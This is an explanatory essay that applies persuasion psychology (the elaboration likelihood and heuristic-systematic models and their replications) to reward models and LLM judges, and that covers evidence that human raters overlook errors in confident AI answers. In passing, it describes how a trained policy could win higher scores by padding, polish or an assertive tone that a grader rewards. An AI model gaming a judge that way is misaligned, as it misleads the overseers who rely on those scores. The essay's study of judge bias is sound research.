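# Do reward models and AI judges respond to surface cues or to arguments?

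## Two routes to persuasion and how learned judges work

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To improve a model's answers, developers need to tell better ones from worse ones, but a training run generates millions of answers, too many for people to read. So developers build a second system to grade them. One common design, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a single score. Another, the LLM judge, is a large language model with written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Both are preference judges, learned systems that score or rank answers. The model that developers train to earn higher scores from such a judge is called the policy.

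A preference judge can make an error that psychologists have long studied in people. Readers sometimes accept a claim because the reasons for it are good, and sometimes because the speaker has a title or the text is long and sounds confident. Persuasion researchers have a theory of when each happens and experiments to tell them apart. The basic experiment only requires researchers to control the message and record the verdict, so they can run it on a preference judge as well as on a person.

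### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced conflicting results. An expert speaker made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others and backfired in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argued that the confusion came from treating two kinds of attitude change as one. On the central route, people change their minds by weighing a message's arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or expertise, and think little about the arguments.

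The two routes differ in elaboration, meaning how much a person thinks about the arguments. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought to a full examination of every argument, and the two routes are its ends. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks her own taxes under the new rules. Another backs the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he finds any tax increase unacceptable.

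Elaboration takes both motivation and ability. A personal stake in the issue and a general taste for thinking raise motivation, while distraction and ignorance of the subject lower ability. If either is missing, people rely on cues, so a person who badly wants to get the answer right but cannot follow the argument may still have to rely on the speaker's reputation. As elaboration falls, cues matter more relative to arguments. But O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, points out that the theory has never included the claim that argument quality stops mattering when people think little, or that a speaker's credibility stops mattering when they think hard.

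The theory also allows the same feature to play different roles depending on the situation: it can serve as an argument, work as a cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The rugged scenery is relevant information about the product for a teenage smoker who cares about image. For a teenager who doesn't smoke, the list may work as a cue, because the number of reasons alone suggests that the brand is good. An attractive speaker can get people to read more closely, which helps a message with strong arguments and hurts one with weak arguments. A feature can bias the reading, too, by making favorable thoughts come more easily than unfavorable ones.

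Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that critics think this flexibility makes the theory hard to falsify, since almost any result will fit one role or another after the fact. An experiment avoids this problem only if the researchers decide in advance what counts as an argument for the judgment at hand and what counts as a cue.

Petty and Cacioppo also predicted that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behavior more. These predictions have little bearing on a judge whose parameters don't change between verdicts.

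### Cues and arguments at the same time

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Her paper *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) contrasted systematic processing, which corresponds to the central route, with heuristic processing, in which people apply rules of thumb such as "experts can usually be believed". In her first experiment, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss that topic at a later session were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were more persuaded when the administrator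 was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference to them.

Chaiken's theory explains more explicitly when people stop thinking. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe people as having an actual and a desired level of confidence in a judgment. People first try to close the gap between the two with rules of thumb, which take little effort. Only if a gap remains do they examine the arguments, and they stop when it closes or their capacity runs out.

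The theory is most useful here for its account of how cues and arguments work in combination. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested this in 1994 with a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a product description with strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture. The description supposedly came from either Consumer Reports magazine or a Kmart promotional pamphlet. Some participants believed that their opinion would carry weight and that local stores would sell the machine, while the rest believed neither.

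Participants with nothing at stake followed the source and ignored the arguments. Among those with a stake, only the arguments affected judgments when the two conflicted, while each had its own effect when they agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source also influenced what these participants thought as they read. The same mixed description prompted more favorable thoughts when it was attributed to Consumer Reports than when it was attributed to Kmart. These participants were motivated to think and did so, but the cue affected their verdict through their reasoning. Having a judge reason at greater length may therefore not stop cues from influencing it.

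Petty and Cacioppo expected a trade-off between cues and arguments, while Chaiken allowed their effects to add up. Chaiken and Ledgerwood draw a sharper contrast, saying that Petty and Cacioppo made the two routes mutually exclusive and so ruled out joint effects. That seems too strong, because Petty and Cacioppo wrote of cues becoming "relatively less important" as scrutiny rises, which allows both to have an effect at once.

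### The single-process rival

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that persuasion works by one process, not two. In their unimodel, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people use both by if-then reasoning. For example, one reader believes that whatever thins the ozone layer should be banned, learns that the refrigerant freon thins it, and concludes that freon should be banned. Another believes that experts are right, learns that an expert wants freon banned, and reaches the same conclusion by the same kind of step.

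Many experiments found that cues and arguments had different effects, perhaps because unmotivated people used whatever information was short and came early. Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed thirteen prominent studies and found that the cue was easier to take in than the arguments in all of them, and came first in nine. To test this explanation, they replaced the usual brief note about a speaker's credentials with a full-page résumé. The speaker's expertise then swayed readers with a personal stake, who rated his proposal at 0.22 when he was an expert and −0.95 when he was not, on a scale from −4 to 4. Readers without a stake showed no reliable difference. A later comparison of the theories, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, favors two processes because the distinction helps to explain when and how attitudes change.

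A study of learned judges can leave this dispute open, because under either theory a researcher can ask how much each feature affects the verdict. But the point about difficulty also applies to learned judges. A label naming a famous author takes no effort to use, while an error in the seventh step of a proof may take a lot of effort to find. If a judge responds to the label and misses the error, the reason may be that the error was harder to find, rather than that the judge is especially susceptible to labels.

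### How a reward model learns to score

Training a reward model starts with comparisons. A person (or sometimes another AI system) sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers usually begin with an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs one number, r, for the whole answer. They connect these numbers to the comparisons with a formula that bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

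P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose a rater preferred A, but the reward model gives A one point and B two. By the formula, the rater's choice had only a 27% chance, so the next adjustment raises A's score and lowers B's by a fair amount. If A already led by three points, the adjustment would be slight. After many thousands of comparisons, developers freeze the parameters and use the model to score answers that no person has rated.

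Each comparison records which answer won but not why. A rater who chose A for its correct reasoning and a rater who chose A for its tidy headings supply the same data point. Any cue that reliably goes along with winning can therefore raise the score, and how much weight it gets depends on the data.

Once trained, such a model scores an answer in one pass, and every token goes through the same stack of layers once. A longer answer therefore takes more computation, but a harder answer of the same length does not. The model also cannot go back over a doubtful line, so it has no obvious counterpart to a person's trying harder. It may still respond to argument quality, since its layers can encode a good deal of knowledge about what sound reasoning looks like. But a researcher who wants to raise elaboration in such a judge would have to build a different one.

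### LLM judges and written reasoning

An LLM judge reads a prompt containing the question, one or two answers, and usually some criteria ("grade for factual accuracy, ignore length"), then outputs a grade or a choice. Changing a criterion means editing a sentence of the prompt, whereas a reward model would need retraining on new comparisons. Developers have also begun to combine the two designs by training judges that write out an assessment before they give a score.

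An LLM judge instructed to give its verdict immediately works much like a reward model. It processes the text once, and the verdict is the next token. If it is instructed to reason first, it makes another pass through its layers for each token of reasoning, with everything written so far available as input. It can then do the arithmetic itself, compare its result with the answer's, and detect a step that does not follow from the one before. Researchers can switch this reasoning on or off, or cap its length, which gives them close to the control an experimenter has over how much a student thinks.

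Petty and Cacioppo distinguished elaboration from mental effort in general, using the example of two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One relates each question to what he knows of the subject. The other doesn't know the material, so he reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and that "c" has come up twice already. He may be working hard, but none of his work bears on the merits of the options. An LLM judge that writes three paragraphs praising an answer's clear structure and professional tone is like the second student. The length of a judge's reasoning is therefore a poor measure of elaboration, and researchers have to test whether the reasoning makes the verdict follow the arguments more closely.

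Ability has other rough counterparts in an LLM judge. A more capable model knows more about the subject, a reference answer in the prompt adds outside knowledge, and pages of irrelevant text might act as a distraction. A counterpart for motivation is harder to find. A researcher can add a line to the prompt about how much the grade matters, but that line may not affect a model the way a personal stake affects a student.

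### Measuring both effects

Researchers can combine all of this in one test modeled on *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), which studied undergraduates. They vary argument quality while keeping the presentation the same, and separately vary a cue while keeping the content the same. They do both under low and high elaboration and measure how far the verdict moves each time. If the judge reaches its verdicts by something like the central route, argument quality should have a large effect and the cue a small one, and more elaboration should widen the difference.

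An invented example shows why both measurements are necessary. Suppose a judge scores answers by the rule

r = a × quality + b × cue

where quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and cue runs from 0 for plain text to 3 for a heavily polished presentation. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into win rates. Below are two judges, one with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the other with a = 2 and b = 0.2.

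| Comparison | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 2, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain beats wrong and polished | 38% | 80% |
| Correct beats wrong, both plain | 73% | 88% |
| Polished beats plain, both equally correct | 82% | 65% |
| Correct and polished beats wrong and plain | 92% | 93% |

A judge with a = 1 and b = 0.5 gives the wrong but polished answer a score of 1.5 and the correct plain one a score of 1, and it prefers the wrong answer about 62% of the time. A judge with a = 2 and b = 0.2 scores them 0.6 and 2, and prefers the correct answer about 80% of the time. Yet this more accurate judge also favors the polished answer in 65% of comparisons where the content is equally good. An experimenter who ran only those comparisons would find a clear cue effect in both judges and might wrongly conclude that both ignore the arguments. A cue effect shows that the cue has some weight, but how the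 arguments fare against it has to be measured separately.

The bottom row shows a different problem, which is that the two judges look almost the same when the better answers in a test set are also more polished, as they often will be if skilled writers produced them. Telling the judges apart requires comparisons in which the correct answer is the less polished one.

Measuring only the effect of quality can mislead too. Suppose both weights of the cue-prone judge double, to a = 2 for quality and b = 1 for polish. Correct now beats wrong 88% of the time when both answers are plain, up from 73%, but the wrong polished answer also beats the correct plain one more often, 73% of the time instead of 62%. The judge is more decisive, but it trades quality against polish exactly as before because the ratio of the weights hasn't changed. That ratio determines how much polish cancels out the difference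 between right and wrong, which is two units at a = 1 and b = 0.5 but ten at a = 2 and b = 0.2. The résumé experiment seems to fit this pattern, since readers with more at stake made more use of the information about the speaker. When researchers have a judge reason before it answers, both weights may change, and the reasoning has helped only if a grows relative to b.

Win rates can be misleading in these comparisons because percentages bunch up near 100. For the cue-prone judge, correctness raises an answer's win rate from 50% to 73% when both answers are plain, but only from 82% to 92% when the answer is also the polished one. The judge's weight on quality is 1 in both cases, so the smaller increase doesn't mean the judge has changed. Comparing the gap in scores, which statisticians call the log-odds, avoids this mistake.

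Real experiments also need a definition of argument quality, and the original research had a weak one. In the ordinary sense, argument quality is how well the reasons given support the conclusion. The psychologists did not specify what makes reasons good. They pretested their messages and called an argument strong if it drew mostly favorable thoughts from people who considered it carefully. O'Keefe objects that this defines strength by persuasive effect rather than by an independent standard of good reasoning, although he grants that the "strong" messages do look better argued. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the measure also failed to separate argument strength from valence, which is roughly how good or bad the consequences in the argument sound. Researchers who test AI judges can often avoid relying on people's reactions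 to define quality, either by inserting a factual error into a correct answer or by using mathematics problems with known solutions. For essays and advice, they face the same problem as the psychologists.

### When length and formatting are evidence

A peripheral cue is a feature that sways a judgment without bearing on what the judge is supposed to assess, so whether a feature counts as one depends on the criterion. If a user asks for a table, including one makes the answer better. If the criterion is how easily a beginner can follow some instructions, numbered steps are part of the quality. But if the criterion is whether a date in the answer is correct, the same numbered steps are irrelevant.

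Length is harder to classify, and persuasion researchers have treated it both as a surface cue and as content. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. In Chaiken's experiment, the number of arguments, six or two, was the difference in content that careful readers were supposed to respond to. Each choice makes sense in its context, because a longer answer may contain more content or just use more words for the same content. A complete proof is longer and better than the same proof with a step missing, but restating the conclusion three times makes a proof longer without making it any sounder.

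Relying on length is harder to fault when the judge cannot check the content. If thorough answers tend to be long, a judge with no better evidence will do better by using length than by guessing. O'Keefe defends this sort of reliance in people, because nobody has time to examine every claim, experts are right more often than non-experts, and a fallible rule can still be sensible. For length, the defense holds only while longer answers tend to be more thorough, and a writer who knows that the grader rewards length can pad an answer without making it more thorough. The defense also doesn't cover a judge that sees two versions of an answer, with the same claims and reasons, and marks the padded one as more correct.

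## The 1981 exam experiment and its replications

In Chaiken's first experiment, students with a stake in the topic found six arguments more persuasive than two. Petty and colleagues saw the difference in number as a weakness, because a reader can notice how many arguments a message has without considering them. The students may have weighed the arguments, or they may have been persuaded by the number alone. For their own experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman wrote two messages of equal length with eight arguments each, so that only someone who thought about the arguments could tell which message was better.

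### An exam next year or in ten years

The researchers gave 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a cover story: a new chancellor was collecting policy proposals, campus radio might broadcast them, and the psychology department was helping to rate the recordings for broadcast quality. Each student then sat in a cubicle and listened over headphones to a speaker who argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate.

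Half the students had read that the chancellor wanted changes for the following year, so the exam would apply to them. The others had read that any changes would come in ten years. The researchers also attributed the proposal either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school. The same man read every version aloud. The strong message used statistics and other data, such as a claim that declining standardized test scores had recovered at universities that introduced the exam. The weak message used opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

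Each of these three factors had two versions, which made eight groups of about 18 students. Afterwards the students rated the exam on several scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. A score of zero is about average, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people differ.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
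| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected to take the exam, strong arguments raised the average score by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while attributing the arguments to the Carnegie Commission rather than the high-school class raised it by only 0.1. Among students who expected to have left before the exam began, the argument effect was about 0.3 and the source effect was 0.7. Students who expected to take the exam preferred the high-school class's strong case to the Commission's weak one by one point. The other students preferred the Commission's weak case by 0.37, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

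The theory predicts that a stake changes how much each feature matters, which statisticians call an interaction. Petty and colleagues found both interactions they expected, one between stake and argument quality (F(1,137) = 6.05, p < .02) and one between stake and source (F(1,137) = 3.92, p < .05). The F statistic compares the variation that goes with a factor to the variation among students in the same group. In an experiment of this size, it has to exceed about 3.91 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the source result was barely significant.

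Another 18 students rated the exam without hearing any message, averaging −0.18. Only two of the eight groups were reliably more favorable than that, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam they expected to take. The Carnegie name alone did not reliably make students more favorable than hearing no message. Petty and colleagues suggested that some students without a stake were rejecting the high-school class as a source, so the source effect may reflect distrust of teenagers as much as trust in experts. But the comparison group was small, and the researchers added it about two years later at the suggestion of the journal's reviewers.

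Students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Carnegie name raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6, so students inferred the author's standing more from the arguments than from the credentials. If a study measures cues by asking people how credible a speaker seemed, and those ratings correlate with agreement, good arguments may have produced both.

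The stake seems to have changed how students evaluated the arguments they heard, and memory does not explain the results. Students who heard the eight strong arguments recalled about four of them, and those who heard the eight weak ones recalled about three. Students with a stake recalled no more than the rest, and students who remembered more arguments did not agree more with the message.

### The number of arguments as a cue

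Chaiken's first experiment gave weaker evidence that having a stake matters than a summary of its results suggests. Six arguments shifted opinions further than two did, by 1.7 points on a 15-point scale among students with a stake and by 0.8 points among the others. The likable speaker had an advantage of 0.6 points among students with a stake and 1.4 points among the others. Chaiken found only the 1.7-point and 1.4-point differences significant, but testing whether the stake had an influence requires comparing the two groups directly. Those tests gave p = .24 and p = .25, which means that differences between the groups at least as large as these would occur about a quarter of the time even if the stake had no influence.

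Her second experiment set the two features against each other. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read a proposal to switch to a trimester system, either from a likable administrator who gave one argument or from an unlikable one who gave five. This time the interaction was significant, F(1,76) = 4.30, p < .05. Students who thought the change was years away moved 4.68 points toward the likable speaker with one argument and 2.18 toward the unlikable speaker with five. Students who thought it was imminent moved more toward the speaker with five arguments, by 3.73 points to 2.78, but that difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that indifferent readers follow a cue than that involved readers follow arguments. The objection that the number of arguments can itself be a cue also applies here.

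Petty and Cacioppo addressed the objection in 1984 by varying the number of arguments and their quality separately. In that study, according to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler's *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985), people who seemed to be using rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Debatrix's *Tip bij cursus argumenteren*, a Dutch guide for debaters, says that additional strong arguments further persuaded people who cared about the outcome, while additional weak ones put them off.

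Adding weak arguments therefore distinguishes the two routes better than adding strong ones, which should help a message on either route. If adding poor reasons to an answer raises the score a person or preference judge gives it, length is working as a cue. A lower score means the judge is at least partly evaluating what the added text says.

Wood and colleagues also suggest that because compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones, people learn to treat length as a sign of strength and then apply that rule to messages they have not examined. A reward model could learn the same rule.

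### Razors and shampoo

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann repeated the design with an advertisement. Their 160 students looked through a booklet of twelve ads, one of them for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Some students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge would be on sale only on the East Coast. The strong version of the ad included the claim that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version included the claim that it floated in water "with a minimum of rust". Either two sports celebrities or two ordinary residents of Bakersfield, California, endorsed the razor.

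On a scale from −4 to 4, strong arguments raised the razor's rating by 3.1 points among students who were about to choose a razor and by 0.9 points among the rest. Celebrities in the ad raised the rating by 1.1 points among students who were not choosing a razor and lowered it slightly among those who were. Both interactions were significant, and the one for arguments was much clearer than in 1981, with F(1,148) = 18.47. Even the students who were not choosing a razor reliably preferred the one with the better arguments, so they were still taking in what the ad said.

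The razor replaced a shampoo that Petty and Cacioppo had used in an earlier study, where attractive endorsers were equally effective whether or not students had a stake, contrary to the prediction. The researchers realized afterwards that an endorser's beautiful hair is some evidence that a shampoo works. For the razor, they chose a cue that most people in a pretest considered irrelevant to the product's merits. Their explanation of the shampoo result is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result, and the theory's critics object to explanations made this way.

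Style can also affect how much people think about a message. In a separate experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more but disrupted the thinking of involved ones.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

These experiments had around twenty people in each group, and small groups tend to produce erratic estimates. The largest attempt to check the theory was *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which repeated ten psychological studies with students from 20 participant pools in the United States and Canada. One of the ten was a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris that also used the graduation exam. It compared people with a high and a low need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking, instead of varying the students' stake. According to the theory, people who enjoy thinking should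 be more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments.

The 1983 experiment had found this, with very large effects. Argument quality accounted for 59% of the variation in students' ratings of the arguments, excluding variation that other factors explained. Its interaction with need for cognition accounted for 17% by the same measure.

Among the 2,365 students in the replication, argument quality explained 3.3% of the variance in ratings. Students rated the strong arguments only slightly higher, though the sample was large enough to make the difference statistically clear (F = 79.9). Students who enjoyed thinking were no more sensitive to argument quality than the others, with an interaction of practically zero (p = .72).

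Ebersole and colleagues considered several explanations for the missing interaction. Their six-item questionnaire on need for cognition was less reliable than the full version (.67 against .87), which would shrink an interaction but probably not erase it in so large a sample. The original researchers had also invited only students from the top and bottom thirds of the scale, which makes a difference between the groups easier to see. When the replicators restricted their analysis in the same way, they still found no interaction. The weaker effect of argument quality didn't obviously explain the result either, because the interaction was, if anything, smaller at the sites where argument quality mattered more.

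Petty and Cacioppo replied with a list of possible flaws in the replication, and in 2017 Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them. They found the interaction with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs protocol. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then repeated this comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). They also found the interaction with the revised protocol, but they could not confirm that this protocol worked better than the old one (p = .135). These studies support the theory's prediction but do not establish why the first replication failed.

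Ebersole and colleagues also report a smaller interaction than the 1983 experiment found. Its f² is 0.025, meaning that it explains one-fortieth as much variation as the statistical model leaves unexplained. The 1983 result converts to an f² of about 0.20, eight times as large, though part of that gap comes from the original's use of extreme groups. A researcher needs a little over 300 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.025, and the 1983 experiment had 114. Ebersole and colleagues recommend the revised protocol for future work, but with large samples.

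None of these three later studies repeats the 1981 experiment, because they sorted students by temperament instead of telling some of them that the exam would affect them. A Purdue dissertation, *The Effects of Involvement, Argument Strength, and Topic Knowledge on Persuasion*, calls the results of experiments on personal stake "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a stake makes people read evenhandedly only if they have few organized beliefs about the topic already, and reports two experiments that gave this idea some support. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of experiments on argument quality found that, on average, better arguments made more difference to people whose circumstances encouraged them to think, which supports the theory.

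A meta-analysis of source effects by Kumkale and colleagues, whose results appear in *Perceived Truth of Statements and Simulated Social Media Postings*, found that a credible source shifts attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations when researchers measure them immediately after the message. In the 1981 experiment, the Carnegie name shifted attitudes by about 0.4 standard deviations on average across students with and without a stake, so its overall effect was typical. The meta-analysis also found that the effect depends on how much people already know, how strongly they already feel and how long after the message researchers ask. Because this moderate effect varies with the audience, an experiment with a single group of raters may give a poor idea of its size elsewhere.

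### What made the strong arguments strong

Petty and Cacioppo classified the exam arguments as strong or weak by the thoughts they drew in pretests, a definition that O'Keefe criticizes. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) quotes a sharper version of the objection from his 1990 book. If careful readers fail to prefer the strong message, a defender of the theory can always reply that the message was not really strong or that the readers were not really thinking. O'Keefe therefore compares announcing that strong arguments persuade careful readers to announcing that bachelors are unmarried.

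The charge is fair against that one finding, but the 1981 experiment also tested two predictions that don't follow from the definition of a strong argument and so could have failed. In the pretests, people had favorable thoughts about the strong arguments when a researcher told them to think. The first prediction was that students would do the same unprompted if the exam was one year away instead of ten. The second was that the nearer date would weaken the influence of the Carnegie name.

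The circular definition is a bigger problem for another conclusion, that students with a stake in the exam responded to good reasoning. A message can draw favorable thoughts because it is logical, but also because it promises things that people want. To separate these possibilities, Areni and Lutz asked people how good or bad each consequence in the original arguments would be, and how likely the exam was to bring it about. The strong arguments' consequences were rated as better, but not as more likely. The strong arguments promised results such as higher starting salaries, while the weak ones offered more parental support or even an increase in students' anxiety. Students could have preferred the strong arguments for these results, without much analysis of the reasoning.

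Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues checked whether the strong arguments were better by an independent standard. Two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, assessed nine strong and nine weak arguments from Petty and Cacioppo's materials using a list of critical questions. For an argument that explains an effect by a cause, for example, one question is whether another explanation is plausible. One of the strong arguments was that average grades at Duke University rose by 31% after the university introduced the exam, against 8% at comparable schools, because students worked harder and professors taught better. The judges noted that students might instead have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

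Overall, about 3% of the judges' answers about the strong arguments were unfavorable, compared with 25% for the weak arguments. The judges also rated the strong arguments higher both on how well they supported the promised consequences and on how desirable those consequences were. So Petty and Cacioppo's arguments did differ in the quality of their reasoning, but the people in Areni and Lutz's study had not noticed this difference.

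### Flaws that readers missed

That left open whether people with a stake would notice bad reasoning when the promised benefits stayed the same. To find out, the Nijmegen researchers wrote a new text in favor of an oral graduation exam. Sixty students read that the exam was coming either to their own university the next year or to the University of Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries.

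The weak version differed only in the support for these promises. Both versions said that average grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but the weak one added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which might explain the rise. For the claim about better teaching, the strong version cited the Ministry of Education and the weak one cited a teacher, who was not an impartial source on whether teachers had improved. The strong version based the claim about salaries on two universities, and the weak one based it on a hotel and catering school.

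The flaws made no detectable difference to how much students liked the exam, and students who expected to take it were no more sensitive to the flaws than the others. The researchers had also asked everyone to spend about three minutes writing down their thoughts. Only two of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the flaws. Half of the students had read the flawed version, so roughly 150 of the thoughts came from students who could have noticed a flaw.

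The lack of an effect on attitudes is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 15 students. The effect of the flaws among students with a stake would have had to be about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and an effect half that size could easily have been missed. The stake may also have been too mild. Students who expected to take the exam reported feeling more involved, but the difference was only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test (t = 1.82). The thoughts students wrote down are better evidence because they show directly what was on students' minds, but a student could notice that a teacher is a biased witness and not write it down.

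*Argument Quality and Persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, 2006) reports a larger experiment by the same group, with a similar result. 120 students each read one of eight texts about an oral exam, and this time the texts varied in the desirability of the consequences as well as the support for them. More desirable consequences made the text more persuasive, but supporting them with figures from a large study rather than the word of one student did not. The students' stake changed neither result, but this is weak evidence because only 15 students read each text. An experiment with 120 people would probably miss an interaction as small as the one in the nine-site study of need for cognition.

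A pretest suggests that the students could distinguish strong arguments from weak ones better than they did in the main experiment. Hustinx and colleagues showed 20 other students each strong argument next to its weak counterpart and asked which was more desirable or more probable, and these students could tell them apart well. Readers in the main experiment saw only one version, inside an article they believed would soon appear in the university newspaper, and nobody had pointed out the key sentence to them.

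### Raters who care but have no training

People who rate answers for a living, or to train an AI model, may be motivated by a bonus or by instructions that stress accuracy. The experiments with exams and razors suggest that such motivation helps when the difference in quality is easy to see. A motivated rater will notice that a floating razor is no great advantage. The Nijmegen results suggest that motivation helps much less when the flaw lies in the link between evidence and conclusion, where a rater has to ask what else could explain a number or whether a witness has an interest in the outcome.

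A rater who misses such a flaw still has to give a verdict. If two answers seem equally well reasoned, their length, tone and apparent authority are among the few remaining differences, and a conscientious rater may use them without feeling careless. That would explain how careful and careless raters could produce the same data on the comparisons where errors are hardest to find. Paying raters more, or asking them to take longer, could therefore improve their verdicts on easy comparisons but not on difficult ones.

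Seeing two answers side by side might help a rater, as it helped the 20 students in Nijmegen. But the students had a much easier task, because each pair of arguments addressed the same claim and the question specified what to compare. Two complete answers may make different claims in a different order, and a rater asked to pick the better one is not directed to the flawed step. The critical questions that the Nijmegen judges worked through would come closer to providing what such a rater lacks, which is guidance on where to look for an error.

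## People rating AI answers: tone, length and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave paid raters of AI answers a list of errors to look for, then tested whether a confident tone made them miss those errors. The language models in the study are long obsolete, so its error rates don't describe current chatbots. The raters are less dated, since they were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, which researchers still use for this kind of work.

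### A list of errors and an overall score

The researchers collected 900 texts, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. A different group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and misrepresenting information in the request. The researchers told this second group to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

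A regression then estimated how much the overall score fell when a text contained each type of error. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual mistakes and misrepresentations lowered it much less. People who give a single score may care more about getting an answer at all than about its accuracy, or they may not have noticed the mistakes, since nobody had told them to check. The regression can't separate these explanations, and it relied on errors reported by other crowdworkers, who may have missed some.

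The raters looking for errors also had trouble judging each quality separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than usual to be false or to contradict itself. Raters still reported more factual errors and contradictions in these answers. They seem to have let a bad overall impression affect their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect.

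### Confident answers and missed errors

For the next experiment, Hosking and colleagues added an instruction, hidden from raters, to the prompt. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two more asked for technical language or for words a child would understand. The experiment used 1,500 answers, including some written without an added instruction. A separate group of raters confirmed that the tone had changed as intended, although they also tended to see complex answers as more assertive.

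Each instruction made the model write a new answer, so the number of real errors could change along with the tone. To estimate that number, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
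| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found them about twice as often in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported misrepresentations of the request less often in assertive answers (2.6%) than in cautious ones (8.5%), while the researchers found them more often in assertive answers (19.3%) than in cautious ones (14.6%). Complex language made little difference to the factual errors that crowdworkers reported.

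The researchers' percentages are based on about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two answers, too few to conclude that assertive answers were less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, if tone had not affected the crowdworkers' ratings, they would have reported far more errors in assertive answers or far fewer in cautious ones. A line in the prompt set the tone regardless of what the model knew, so tone was a peripheral cue for factual accuracy.

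Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This result is harder to interpret, since raters may call an answer assertive because they think it is good. The cautious answers scored lowest, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal deserves a low score. Raters preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive, but they may have been responding to content as much as to length.

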